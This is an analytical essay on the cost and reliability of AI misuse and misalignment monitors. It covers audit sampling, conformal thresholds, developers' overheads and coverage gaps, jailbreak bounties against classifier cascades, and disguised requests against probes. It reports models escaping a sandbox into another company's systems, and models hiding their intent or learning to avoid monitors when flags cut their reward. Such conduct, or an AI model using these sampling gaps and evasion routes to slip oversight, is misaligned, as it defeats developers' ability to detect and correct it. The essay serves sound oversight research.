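The example assumes that the low band contains ten harmful exchanges. A real developer doesn't know the number, because nobody checks the low band. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that labels from the selected items alone can't put any useful limit on what a filter has missed. Two services could have identical escalated exchanges, even if one had no harm in the rest of its traffic and the other had a great deal. Checking the escalated exchanges more carefully wouldn't reveal the difference, so the developer has to check a random sample of the traffic that the monitor cleared.

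When harm is rare, the sample has to be very large. If m harmful exchanges are hidden in the cleared traffic and the developer checks a random fraction f of it, the chance of finding none is about (1 − f)^m. To rule out m misses with 95% confidence, the developer needs to find nothing in a sample large enough to bring that chance down to 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/m)

For all but the smallest m, this comes to about three times the cleared traffic divided by m.

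Suppose a probe escalates 5.5% of a million exchanges and clears the other 945,000, and 90 of the escalated exchanges prove harmful. The table shows how many cleared exchanges the developer would have to check, and what human reviewers would charge at five minutes per exchange and $50 an hour. The last column gives the lowest share of all harmful exchanges that the probe could have escalated if the audit finds no harmful ones among those it checks.

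| Misses to rule out | Exchanges to check | Cost of human review | Share escalated, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 245,000 | $1,020,000 | 91% |
| 50 or more | 55,000 | $229,000 | 65% |
| 100 or more | 28,000 | $116,000 | 48% |
| 1,000 or more | 2,800 | $12,000 | 8% |

If an audit of 2,800 exchanges finds no harmful ones, the probe could still be missing nine harmful exchanges in ten. Even if the probe had missed only five harmful exchanges, the largest audit, a sample of 245,000, would include at least one of them 78% of the time. The developer would then need to check still more exchanges to establish the same limit.

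Choosing the sample cleverly doesn't remove the need for this many checks if the guarantee has to hold wherever the misses are. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that any valid audit, even an adaptive one, needs a number of checks proportional to the cleared traffic divided by m.

A developer who accepts an estimate with a margin of error can make better use of its checks by sampling suspicious items more often. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that estimates every day what share of views go to content that breaks a given rule. An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and its risk score. The estimate corrects for this by giving more weight to items that were less likely to be selected, so an item with a one-in-ten chance counts as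 ten items. In production, using the risk scores put 6 to 11 times as many violations into samples of the same size.

Relying too heavily on the scores widens the margin of error. In a simulation, weighting by the score narrowed the margin by 46%, but weighting by its fourth power made the margin 2.9 times as wide as weighting by the score itself. A sample weighted by the probe's own scores will also rarely include the misses that matter most to a monitor's developer, which are harmful exchanges that the probe confidently scores as safe. Scores from an unrelated monitor would be better for finding them.

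Pinterest has a language model do most of the labelling, which cuts the cost but brings back false alarms. Dobi and colleagues point out that when 0.1% of items break a rule and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the flagged items are false alarms.

Harm is much rarer still in the audit of 945,000 exchanges. Suppose the probe missed ten harmful ones. If a judge with a 0.1% false positive rate read 245,000 of the cleared exchanges, it would raise about 245 false alarms, and the sample would contain two or three of the harmful ones. People would only need to review the exchanges the judge flagged. The judge would cost about $800 and the reviewers about $1,000, compared with a million dollars for human review of the whole sample. If the judge misses 10% of harmful exchanges at random, the sample has to grow to about 272,000 to compensate. If it always misses harm disguised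 in a certain way, no sample is large enough to reveal that harm, so some of the audit should still go straight to people.

Small audits are practical if they run continuously. In the example with 10,000 exchanges a day, moving 50 of the 500 judge calls from the middle band to a random sample of unread traffic would mean catching about two fewer harmful exchanges a day. The sample would turn up roughly one harmful exchange a week, or 15 in 100 days, enough for a rough estimate of the misses if traffic stayed similar. A developer who changes the threshold because of an audit needs a fresh sample to measure the new one. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists audits of internal traffic among the company's checks. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI has acknowledged that it can't yet confidently measure miss rates on open-ended real traffic.

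### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

False alarms are much easier to control. A developer can simply pick the threshold that flags 1% of a harmless sample, but the rate on new traffic may be higher by chance. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced, adds a small margin to allow for this. For a limit ε and n harmless examples, the developer picks the lowest threshold at which

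(false alarms + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

With 999 examples and a limit of 1%, the threshold may flag at most nine of them. A new harmless exchange then sets off the alarm if its score is among the ten highest of all 1,000. If all 1,000 come from the same traffic, the new one is equally likely to have any rank, so it has a 1% chance of being flagged.

That guarantee holds on average over many possible samples, so an unlucky sample can still give a threshold that is too low. A stricter version keeps the rate within the limit for 95% of samples. It needs more examples, and Gao gives a formula for how many. The table shows the smallest number of harmless examples needed to set a threshold at all.

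| Limit on false alarms | On average | With 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

At these minimum sizes, the threshold has to sit at the highest harmless score in the sample, so it may miss many harmful exchanges. More examples allow a lower threshold. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few to establish even the 10% limit with 95% confidence. The minimum sizes are small for a live service. At a base rate of 0.01%, a random sample of 3,000 exchanges will usually contain no harmful ones, so a developer can recalibrate every day with hardly any labelling.

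In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) apply the method to answers that are still being written. Their CRC Monitor takes a safety score at every step and raises an alarm the first time the score crosses a fixed threshold. They calibrate the threshold on whole sequences, so a harmless sequence counts as a false alarm if its score crosses the threshold at any step. This keeps false alarms from adding up over a long session, provided the calibration sessions are as long as the real ones.

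On mathematics problems and harmful conversations, the simple threshold kept false alarms within the limit and usually raised the alarm sooner than e-valuator, a more complicated method that learns from the history of scores. How much it caught depended mainly on the monitor that supplied the scores. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a news summary of the work, reports that at a 20% false alarm limit, the threshold caught about 99.5% of harmful outputs when it used a classifier trained for the task. The summary also reports that with Llama Guard on conversations from Anthropic's red-teaming, the threshold caught about 32%, compared with about 54% for e-valuator.

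Calibration can't make up for a weak signal. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced a 7-billion-parameter verifier with the monitored model's own token probabilities, which take almost no compute to obtain, the share of wrong solutions caught fell from over 90% to about 50% at a false alarm limit near 30%. They tested limits from 5% to 50%, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the method would perform at the 0.1% that a blocking monitor needs.

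The guarantee fails if live traffic differs from the calibration sample, as it evidently did on AgentDojo. It also requires the error rate to move in only one direction as the setting changes, which may not hold in a cascade. If a developer widens the band of scores that go to the judge, the judge clears some exchanges that the probe used to flag and flags some that the probe used to clear, so false alarms may rise or fall. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the error can then exceed the limit by almost any amount. They address this by assigning each setting the highest error found at that setting or any more cautious one. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) extends the method to cascades. It reports 30% lower costs than a baseline on one language-understanding test, but with a risk limit of 45%, which is far too loose for a misuse monitor.

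The same formula can limit misses if it is calibrated on harmful examples instead of harmless ones. Harmful examples usually have to come from red-teaming, so the guarantee covers only attacks like the testers' and can't replace a random audit. Meeting the limit may also take far more judge calls than the budget allows. In the example with three bands, a 5% limit calibrated on the 100 harmful exchanges permits four misses, but the low band contains ten of those exchanges. If scores within that band didn't help find them, the judge would have to read about 60% of the band to catch the other six, and all of the middle and high bands, for a total of roughly 6,400 calls instead of 500.

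## What developers spend on monitoring

A developer's monitoring budget limits how many judge calls it can make, and no large developer appears to have published its full monitoring budget. Anthropic and OpenAI have each given an overhead percentage for one system. Google has described its probes in detail but has not said how much they add to the cost of running Gemini.

| Developer | Date | Figure | Measured against | Traffic covered |
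|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January 2026 | About 1% | Compute for running Claude Opus 4.0 | User exchanges, checked mainly for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| OpenAI | August 2026 | About 20% | Inference compute being monitored | Training and testing of its most capable models with tools, and all tool use by one model, Astra |
| Google | January 2026 | None | – | User prompts to Gemini, checked for help with cyberattacks |
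| Anthropic | August 2026 | 0.02% to 100% | Share of traffic that a monitor reads | The company's own use of Claude |

### Why 1% and 20% aren't rival estimates

The Anthropic and OpenAI systems in the first two rows do different jobs, so the twentyfold difference between their figures doesn't mean that Anthropic monitors its models more efficiently.

Anthropic's 1% covers only the cascade of a probe and a text classifier, which screens user traffic for a narrow class of harm and decides whether to refuse. It excludes self-assessment, another part of Anthropic's user monitoring, which reportedly adds as much as another 2%. *AI Safety at the Frontier* points out that both this system and Google's address misuse by people, not misbehaviour by the model itself.

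OpenAI's system is mainly meant to catch misbehaviour by the model. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) traces the system to two events. In July, OpenAI models that were being tested for hacking skills escaped their sandbox and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. In August, tests of the then unreleased Astra gave such strong results that OpenAI couldn't rule out a "critical" level of cyber capability.

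Before that, OpenAI mainly monitored internal deployments of its best models and its largest reinforcement learning runs, and didn't cover all training and inference with tools. It requires the new system for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as one called Sol. For Astra, it requires the system whenever the model uses tools. The monitors look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. Evidence of any of these may be scattered through a long session.

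The percentages also don't show which company spends more. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute to serve users and 5 units on research runs that need close monitoring. A 1% overhead on the first and a 20% overhead on the second would each use one unit. OpenAI's baseline also covers only the inference part of a training run. If generating answers took 60% of a run's compute and updating the model took the rest, a 20% overhead on inference would add 12% to the run's total compute.

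Much of the gap probably comes from how much text the compute-intensive monitors process. Anthropic's probe escalates about 5.5% of exchanges to a text classifier. For the total overhead to be 1%, the classifier must use about 18% as much compute as Opus 4.0 does on the same exchange. If a judge as large as Opus processed those exchanges instead, the overhead would be at least 5.5%.

Agent sessions take much more compute to check. In the earlier example of a session with 200 tool calls and 200,000 tokens, a 20% overhead would let a judge as large as the monitored model read 40,000 tokens. But a judge that starts at a random point with nothing in its cache must read 100,000 tokens on average. The budget would therefore allow only one check per 500 tool calls, or one per 50 if the judge were a tenth of the size. So 20% isn't obviously generous for agent sessions.

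Anthropic and OpenAI may not mean the same thing by compute. In its 1% figure, Anthropic counts the probe as adding almost no compute, which is right if compute means arithmetic operations. But a throughput loss like the 4.8% that Reflection AI measured would be several times the overhead that Anthropic reports. OpenAI doesn't define "inference compute", so its 20% may or may not include such losses.

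Neither percentage includes research that the company delayed. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, partly to extend its monitoring, and in August its largest planned run was still on hold. Two weeks is about 4% of a year, but not all of that time should be attributed to monitoring, because OpenAI also used it to secure and attack its own research environments.

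Constantin reports that OpenAI won't bill customers for the 20%. Most of the work the system covered in August was OpenAI training and testing its own models, so there was no customer to bill.

### OpenAI's layers

By late October 2026, OpenAI listed four automated layers in its internal monitoring system, followed by a human response. Layer 0 consists of activation probes, layer 1 is a model that reviews activity, layer 2 is an investigative agent and layer 3 is an automated investigation.

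The August post explains how such a system works, though it divides the later stages differently. The probes run on every token the monitored model generates and pass possible concerns to the next stage. Each later stage is more sophisticated and uses more compute than the one before. Together, these stages examine the agent's tool actions, any reasoning it has written and the full sequence of events.

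An investigative agent can presumably do more than a reviewer, which typically gets a fixed piece of text and returns a verdict. The agent can decide what to look at next, such as a file that the monitored model changed an hour earlier, and keep going until it has an answer. This makes its compute use hard to predict, because clearing an innocent but complicated session may take longer than confirming an obvious theft.

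OpenAI says that the overhead varies substantially between workloads, and differences in how much the probes escalate are a likely reason. In a test of hacking skills, the model is supposed to break into systems, so the probes may escalate a large part of the session. They should escalate very little during training on mathematics problems. An average of 20% could therefore combine a few percent on mathematics with well over 50% on cyber evaluations. A developer budgeting from the average would need to know which of these workloads its own work more closely resembles.

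The system is fast for an after-the-fact review, but an agent can do a lot before anyone stops it. If an alert takes the full 30 minutes that OpenAI aims for and staff take another 30 to check it, an agent that makes a tool call every ten seconds will make 360 more calls. This is probably why OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly when it introduced the monitoring, since an agent that can't reach the internet can do less damage in an hour.

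OpenAI evaluates the monitors by running them on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, having people or models try to get past them, and auditing current internal traffic. Only the audits can find misses in ordinary traffic, and OpenAI can't yet measure miss rates there with confidence, so nobody can say how much detection the 20% provides.

The October account covers customers' use of Astra separately from the internal system. The earlier August estimate of 20% may not apply to customers, whose requests will differ considerably from training and evaluation runs.

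### Google's probes in Gemini

Research by Kramár and colleagues informed the misuse probes that Google runs in the public versions of Gemini. *AI Safety at the Frontier* says Google and Anthropic use the same basic design, a cascade that starts with a probe.

The researchers report that a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model monitor. Converting that figure into a share of Gemini's running costs would require knowing how much traffic goes to a second stage.

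In the research, the best settings deferred between 3% and 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the monitored model were also Flash, this second stage would add roughly 3% to 8% to the compute for reading prompts, plus some for the judge's instructions. The increase in total compute would be a smaller percentage because the judge doesn't read the answers, and smaller still if Flash were checking prompts for a larger model. But Google's deployed service may use different settings, a different second stage, or no second stage.

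### How Anthropic monitors its own use of Claude

Anthropic also monitors Claude's internal use, where agents write code and run experiments. This monitoring is closer to OpenAI's 20% system than the 1% classifiers are. Anthropic described it in an August 2026 Risk Report, and a blog post from ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reproduces the sampling rates.

Two models do the checking. Claude Opus 4.6 reads only what the monitored model wrote (the completion), including its extended thinking (the reasoning it writes before acting). Claude Opus 4.8 also reads the prompt. The last column of the table is an added calculation of how many times an agent would have to repeat an isolated violation before there was a 95% chance that the monitor had read at least one.

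| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked | Repeats for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions with extended thinking, from common agent software | Completion | All | 1 |
| Completions with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Completion | 5% | 59 |
| Tool calls with significant effects, from common coding agents | Prompt and completion | 25% | 11 |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and completion | 0.2% | About 1,500 |
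| Everything else | Prompt and completion | 0.02%, inconsistently | About 15,000 |

The calculation assumes that the categories don't overlap, but one action may fall under two monitors. A monitor may also fail to flag a violation it reads, so the sampling rate is an upper limit on the detection rate. A monitor that reads 0.2% of one kind of traffic will miss at least 99.8% of the isolated violations in it.

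For coding agents, coverage is better than the 25% sampling rate for significant tool calls. A prompt late in a session usually contains much of what happened before, so one sampled call lets the monitor read earlier ones too. If a session has five significant tool calls, there is a 76% chance that the system samples at least one. This probably explains how roughly half of the tokens from agent software can reach the prompt-and-completion monitor at some point, as ai.rud.is reports. Because the monitor sees some calls only through later prompts, it may read about a violation long after it happened.

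Sampling rates allow a guess at how much compute monitoring takes. Suppose the monitored model writes 300 of every 1,000 tokens that a session adds, and the rest are file contents and tool results. A monitor of the same size that reads every completion would then add about 30% to the compute, not counting its own instructions and reasoning. Reading the prompt as well takes much more compute. In a 200,000-token session, one such check at a random point would add about 50%. On these assumptions, Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents could well use more compute, as a percentage of the work it covers, than OpenAI's. Anthropic's percentage would be lower if the monitored model is much larger than Opus.

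After the two monitors, a second stage removes false positives and passes about 50 trajectories (records of an agent's actions) a week to researchers. Reading them at half an hour each would take 25 hours. The automated stages have to be strict to keep the number of trajectories this low. If the monitors checked a million completions in a week and wrongly flagged 0.1%, the second stage would have to clear 95% of those flags to leave 50.

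### Gaps in coverage

According to ai.rud.is, the Risk Report acknowledges that the monitoring doesn't cover all of Anthropic's use of agents, and that there are simple ways to turn it off. Anthropic gives the specifics only in an unredacted version. A gap like this may matter more than the sampling rates, because a model that could disable the monitor wouldn't have to rely on its actions going unsampled.

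Coverage has also been a problem for the blocking classifiers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* draws on the same Risk Report, which covers the period to 15 July 2026. Anthropic first released models with the bioweapon classifiers in May 2025 but didn't run them on contractors' chats until April 2026. It announced its 1% figure during those eleven months. The percentage was accurate for the traffic it described, but it didn't measure how many other chats the company left out.

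Computing costs are unlikely to explain the omission. At the prices used earlier, a guard model with 4 billion parameters could process 133 million exchanges of 2,000 tokens for about $4,400. Even a judge model with 400 billion parameters could process them for about $440,000.

Anthropic has since added monitoring to its training as well. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks while it built a classifier to monitor them. If flags lowered a model's reward, the model might learn to avoid flags instead of the flagged behaviour, so Anthropic modified the classifier to remove that incentive. OpenAI lists the same concern in its October account. The 1% figure doesn't include this work because it refers to user traffic and dates from months earlier.

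### Monitors that turn activations into text

Anthropic's internal monitors rely heavily on what the model writes, especially its reasoning, and this reliance is becoming riskier. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. If this trend continues, a developer could keep paying to read every completion while learning less from each one.

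Lindsey's team, which studies what happens inside Anthropic's models, announced on 3 December 2026 that it had shifted towards safety work that could produce useful results within 6 to 18 months. One line of work translates a model's activations into ordinary text, which lets a person or another model read some of what it was processing even when it wrote nothing down. These tools already support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

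Translators also seem likely to use much more compute than a probe, because they have to generate sentences. If a translator were as large as the monitored model and wrote a 50-token description after every 50 tokens, it would roughly double the compute. Writing one description per 2,000-token exchange would add 2.5%. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest using translators late in a cascade, on activity that a less compute-intensive monitor has already escalated. However, that monitor would have to detect the unspoken reasoning first.

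### What it would take to compare budgets

To compare two companies' monitoring budgets, an outsider would need to know what share of each company's traffic is monitored and the overhead on that share. OpenAI has given the overhead and described which traffic it monitors, but not what share of its inference that represents. Anthropic has given the coverage of its internal monitoring in some detail, but calculating overhead from a sampling rate also requires the length of the prompts and the relative sizes of the models.

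Comparing value for money would be even harder, because it would require miss rates and false positive rates on similar traffic, as well as the cost of the staff who handle alerts. A company with a 5% overhead that caught most violations would be better protected than one with a 20% overhead that caught half, but the second would look more careful to a reader who saw only the published overheads.

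Developers have good reason to keep some details of their monitoring secret. Publishing which traffic is not monitored, or how to switch a monitor off, would help anyone trying to avoid monitoring, which could include a model trained on that information. Other details are commercially sensitive. For example, the ratio of a monitor's compute to that of the model it monitors gives competitors a clue to the size of both. Neither reason applies strongly to a single overall figure, such as the share of its inference compute that a company uses for monitoring.

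Anthropic has proposed that developers publish more, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out measures of how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people can oversee and stop AI agents, and how a company divides its compute, with a snapshot of each for Anthropic. A compute breakdown would help readers estimate monitoring budgets only if it listed monitoring separately and other developers used the same categories. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These evaluators could check a monitor's coverage and miss rate without publishing the details someone would need to evade it.

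## Whether cheap monitors withstand deliberate evasion

A miss rate that an outside evaluator measures this month may be wrong next month, because the traffic can change. Sometimes it changes without anyone trying to defeat the monitor. For example, users may start pasting in longer documents, and a probe trained on short prompts then misses attacks inside long ones. Once the developer retrains the probe on long prompts, the fix should last until the traffic changes again.

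People who want harmful help can try another version of a refused request, or look for a new gap when the developer closes one. The monitored model can also learn to evade the monitor if its training rewards it for going unflagged. A user can change only the text that goes into the model, whereas training changes the model's parameters, and with them the activations that a probe reads and the reasoning that a judge reads.

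### The argument that cheap monitors fail first

The monitors that use the least compute may be the first to fail under deliberate evasion. A probe or small guard has far fewer parameters than a large judge, so it can presumably recognise fewer versions of the same harmful request. Its boundary between harmful and harmless is also simpler, so an attacker should need fewer attempts to locate it. In a cascade, an attacker has to get past only the first stage, because whatever that stage clears never reaches the judge.

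Published tests support only parts of this argument. If all of it is right, a cascade saves compute by giving up protection against determined attackers, who may be the ones a developer most wants to stop.

### Paid attacks on Anthropic's four systems

Cunningham and colleagues offered rewards for breaking each of Anthropic's four classifier systems. Attackers received eight questions related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and had to find one approach that got detailed answers to all of them. Language models graded each answer against a checklist based on what a model without safeguards had written. An answer passed if it got at least half the score of that model's answer, and an approach that produced passing answers to six or more questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

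| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Single exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Probe, then text classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The intervals are an added calculation. If attackers find vulnerabilities independently and at a constant rate, and m is the number they would find on average in a campaign of that size, the chance of finding exactly k is given by the Poisson distribution:

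P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

For the final system, k is 1. The chance of finding one or none would be only 2.5% if m were 5.57, and the chance of finding any would also be only 2.5% if m were 0.025. Dividing these two values of m by 198,000 queries gives the range of 0.1 to 28.1 per million. The real uncertainty is larger because one person's attempts aren't independent.

These results are too sparse to show whether the three newer systems differ in robustness. Attackers found eight vulnerabilities in them over 993,000 queries, split 2, 5 and 1. If all three were equally robust, the average split would be 1.8, 4.6 and 1.6. Cunningham and colleagues call the final system the most robust of the four, but showing that would take a far larger test. If the true rates of the two cascades were those in the table, each would need about 8 million queries to give an 80% chance of a statistically significant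 difference. At the pace of the final campaign, that would take about 68,000 hours of attacks on each.

The evidence that the newer systems are stronger than the oldest is better but not conclusive. If all four systems were equally strong, the oldest would account for at least 13 of the 21 vulnerabilities by chance between 4% and 5% of the time.

The paper also points out that the final system had the longest minimum discovery time, at 30 hours. This is weak evidence that the system is harder to break, because attackers found only one vulnerability in it, and the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single one. The five discoveries in the text cascade took slightly longer on average, at 33 hours, and attackers reported all of these times themselves.

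Anthropic changed the rules before testing the two cascades, which makes them harder to compare with the earlier systems. Queries no longer used up attackers' credits, so attackers may have sent more of them for each discovery, which would lower the discovery rate. Anthropic also paid more for approaches that worked on every question and less for partial ones, which could have discouraged some reports, although an approach that worked on six of the eight questions still counted as a high-risk vulnerability. But attackers now received sample questions with grading checklists, which made their work more efficient, and Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions. Overall, the changes could have raised or lowered the discovery rate.

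No one in the bounty programme found an approach that worked on all eight questions against either cascade. Experts outside the programme found such approaches for the cascade of two text classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The bounty results therefore show only how the system held up against the participants, and stronger attackers evidently exist. The paper reports no comparable outside attempt on the final system, which relies on a probe.

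The final system matters most to the argument about low-compute monitors because its first stage, a probe, uses almost no compute. Attackers found one vulnerability in 198,000 queries. If putting the probe first had made the system ten times easier to beat than the text cascade, they would have found about 17. The result rules out a tenfold weakening, at least against these attackers, but not a twofold or threefold one.

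### Disguised requests in Google's tests

Google's results look much worse. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro disguise requests for help with cyberattacks. An automated grader checked that each disguised request still produced an answer as harmful as the one a Gemini model without safety training gave to the original. The rolling-means probe that the researchers selected missed 42% of the 431 test cases, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 34%. The margins of error are four to five percentage points, too small to explain Flash's lead over the probe.

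The order reverses on a separate set of known jailbreaks, which the researchers took from public sources and applied to their ordinary attack prompts. The probe missed 2.4% of the resulting prompts, Flash 8.7% and Pro 10.6%. The probe's training data included neither the disguised requests nor the known jailbreaks.

Thresholds also affect the ranking. The next table includes the results for two probes when the researchers gave misses a fifth of their usual weight, which led to stricter thresholds. (The weighting also affected which training run they kept for each probe.)

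| Monitor | Disguised requests missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Legitimate security questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.7% | 8.7% | 0.3% | 14.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.9% | 10.6% | 0.2% | 6.7% |
| Rolling-means probe | 42.5% | 2.4% | 0.7% | 6.7% |
| Rolling-means probe, stricter | 69.6% | 7.7% | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Single-maximum version | 23.0% | 3.6% | 0.5% | 12.8% |
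| Single-maximum version, stricter | 53.1% | 8.0% | 0.04% | 6.0% |

Which comparison is fair depends on which false-alarm rate the developer wants to hold equal. At a stricter threshold, the rolling-means probe flags the same share of ordinary prompts as Pro but misses twice as many disguised requests. At its usual threshold, it flags the same share of legitimate security questions as Pro, and the gap in missed disguised requests shrinks to nine percentage points. The single-maximum version roughly matches Flash on disguised requests and security questions but flags more ordinary prompts.

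A low miss rate can also come from flagging too many harmless prompts. One MultiMax probe missed 4% of the disguised requests, but it flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts.

The 42% miss rate is compatible with Anthropic's single vulnerability because the tests measure different things. Google counted misses on single requests, while an attacker on Anthropic's system had to get answers to at least six of eight questions. If a disguise had an independent 42% chance of getting each question past a monitor, and the attacker had one try per question, the attack would succeed about 6% of the time. With a 21% chance per question, this would fall to 0.2%, so halving the miss rate would make a successful attack about 40 times less likely. The actual effect is smaller because real attackers can retry, and a disguise that works on one question is more likely to work on the next.

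A developer should choose the measure that fits the harm. Six out of eight is reasonable if an attacker needs many correct answers to build a weapon, but the miss rate per request matters more if one working piece of attack code is enough. The subject probably also contributes to the gap, since requests for attack code look much more like ordinary work than questions about nerve agents do.

Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. They also cite other researchers' finding that attackers who know how a defence works can bypass most published defences. That finding covers defences that use a lot of compute too, so it's a reason to distrust monitors in general, not evidence that those using little compute are easier to evade.

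### How well the premises hold

Even a small probe can draw on the capacity of a much larger model, because it reads that model's activations. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks. It let through fewer attacks than the smaller of their two text classifiers and only slightly more than the larger one, which was based on Claude Haiku 4.5.

That comparison may overstate how well the probe resists evasion. The attackers presumably wrote those exchanges to get past text classifiers, which the probe was being compared with, and not the probe itself. The test also counted an attack as stopped if the monitor flagged it at any point, even after the model had written much of a harmful answer.

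In Google's results, the more expensive Pro missed more disguised requests than Flash, so a larger compute budget didn't guarantee fewer misses. The miss rate also depended heavily on how a probe combined its token scores. Two linear probes with the same number of weights and the same training method each flagged about 1% of ordinary short prompts. The one that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 70% of known jailbreaks, while the one that took the highest moving average missed 3%. But the second probe raised far more false alarms on long prompts and on harmless conversations about security.

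It is also harder to learn a probe's boundary by trial than its simplicity suggests. Users of a closed model see neither the activations nor the scores, only whether the system refused. In a cascade, they don't even see what the first stage decided, and about 99% of the probe's flags in Anthropic's final system have no visible result. (If a model's parameters are public, anyone can study its activations, but they can also run it with no monitor at all.)

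Kramár and colleagues tested whether feedback helps an attacker. They had a language model attack a monitored model with 100 harmful requests, using 20 separate runs for each request and up to ten attempts per run. After each attempt, the attacking model learned whether it had got past the monitor and whether the answer was harmful. The researchers compared this with simply repeating the first attempt. If M of N runs succeed at the first attempt, the chance that at least one of T independent repeats succeeds is

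1 − (1 − M/N)^T

If 4 of 20 runs succeed on the first attempt at a request, ten repeated attempts would include at least one success 89% of the time. Across all 100 requests, plain repetition succeeded more often than feedback for every number of attempts above one. When the attacking model could also see successful and failed attempts from other runs, feedback did better, but by a negligible margin.

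For that attacker, the number of attempts mattered more than anything it learned from them. A skilled person or a newer model may learn more from a refusal. The people who attacked Anthropic's self-assessment system reportedly learned from its blocks.

The first stage of a cascade has a much lower threshold than a monitor that refuses requests by itself. Suppose harmful and harmless scores follow normal distributions with the same spread. A threshold that flags 0.1% of harmless traffic is 3.1 standard deviations above the harmless average, and one that flags 5.5% is 1.6 above it. A probe that catches half of a given kind of attack at the stricter threshold would catch 93% at the lower one.

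Real scores may not be normally distributed, and attackers can look for methods that change the distribution. The lenient threshold helps against attacks that lower the probe's score somewhat, but not against those that make a harmful exchange score the same as ordinary traffic, because the developer would have to escalate a large share of all traffic to catch it.

### When training rewards going unflagged

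Neither the Anthropic study nor the Google study tests a model that has learned to avoid its own monitor. Training could challenge a monitor much more than paid attackers do, because a training run can include millions of attempts, and each update can adjust billions of parameters in ways that reduce the number of flags.

If flags reduce a model's reward, the model can avoid the penalty equally well by misbehaving less or by making its misbehaviour harder to detect. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising "bad thoughts" in models' written reasoning did not stop most of the misbehaviour and made the models hide their intent.

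Developers keep some monitors out of training to check whether a model has learned to evade the others. Suppose monitors A and B each flag 5% of a model's sessions, and the developer penalises the model in training only when A flags it. If A's rate falls to 0.5% and B's stays at 5%, the model has probably learned to avoid A. If both fall to 0.5%, it has more likely stopped misbehaving. The developer could not distinguish these cases using A alone.

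This works only if B detects misbehaviour differently from A, because otherwise the same evasion may work on both. The developer also has to be careful how it uses B's results, because repeatedly changing the training until B raises fewer flags selects for models that B doesn't flag, which is a slower way of training against B.

Probes use so little compute that a developer can easily run several and keep some of them out of training. But even a probe kept out of training can stop working as the model changes, and the resulting drop in its flag rate would look like an improvement in the model's behaviour. Before trusting the lower rate, the developer would need to test the probe on labelled exchanges from the updated model.

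Training can also make a model easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its output. They measure this with mutual information, the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output:

mutual information = H(output) − H(output | reasoning)

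H is entropy, as in the consistency checks described earlier. If a model complies with half of a set of harmful requests, and its reasoning always makes clear which ones, the reasoning carries one bit of information about whether it complies. It carries none if it is unrelated to what the model does.

Because the reward needs no monitor and no labels, it doesn't teach the model to avoid a particular monitor. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, one of them through training against a monitor. Monitorability, which AISI defines as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular AI system, improved in all three. In models whose reasoning hadn't deteriorated in this way, the training also made both probes and monitors that read the reasoning better at predicting unsafe responses. In principle, though, a model could earn the reward with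 reasoning that predicts its output but that a human or another model can't follow.

### Making evasion harder

Combining monitors that make different errors makes evasion harder, but probably by less than tests on fixed data suggest. Suppose a system flags a request when either of two monitors flags it, and the monitors miss 42% and 21% of disguised requests, as Google's probe and Flash did. If their misses are independent, about 9% of disguised requests get past both. If the probe also misses every request that Flash misses, 21% get past both, and including the probe only adds false alarms.

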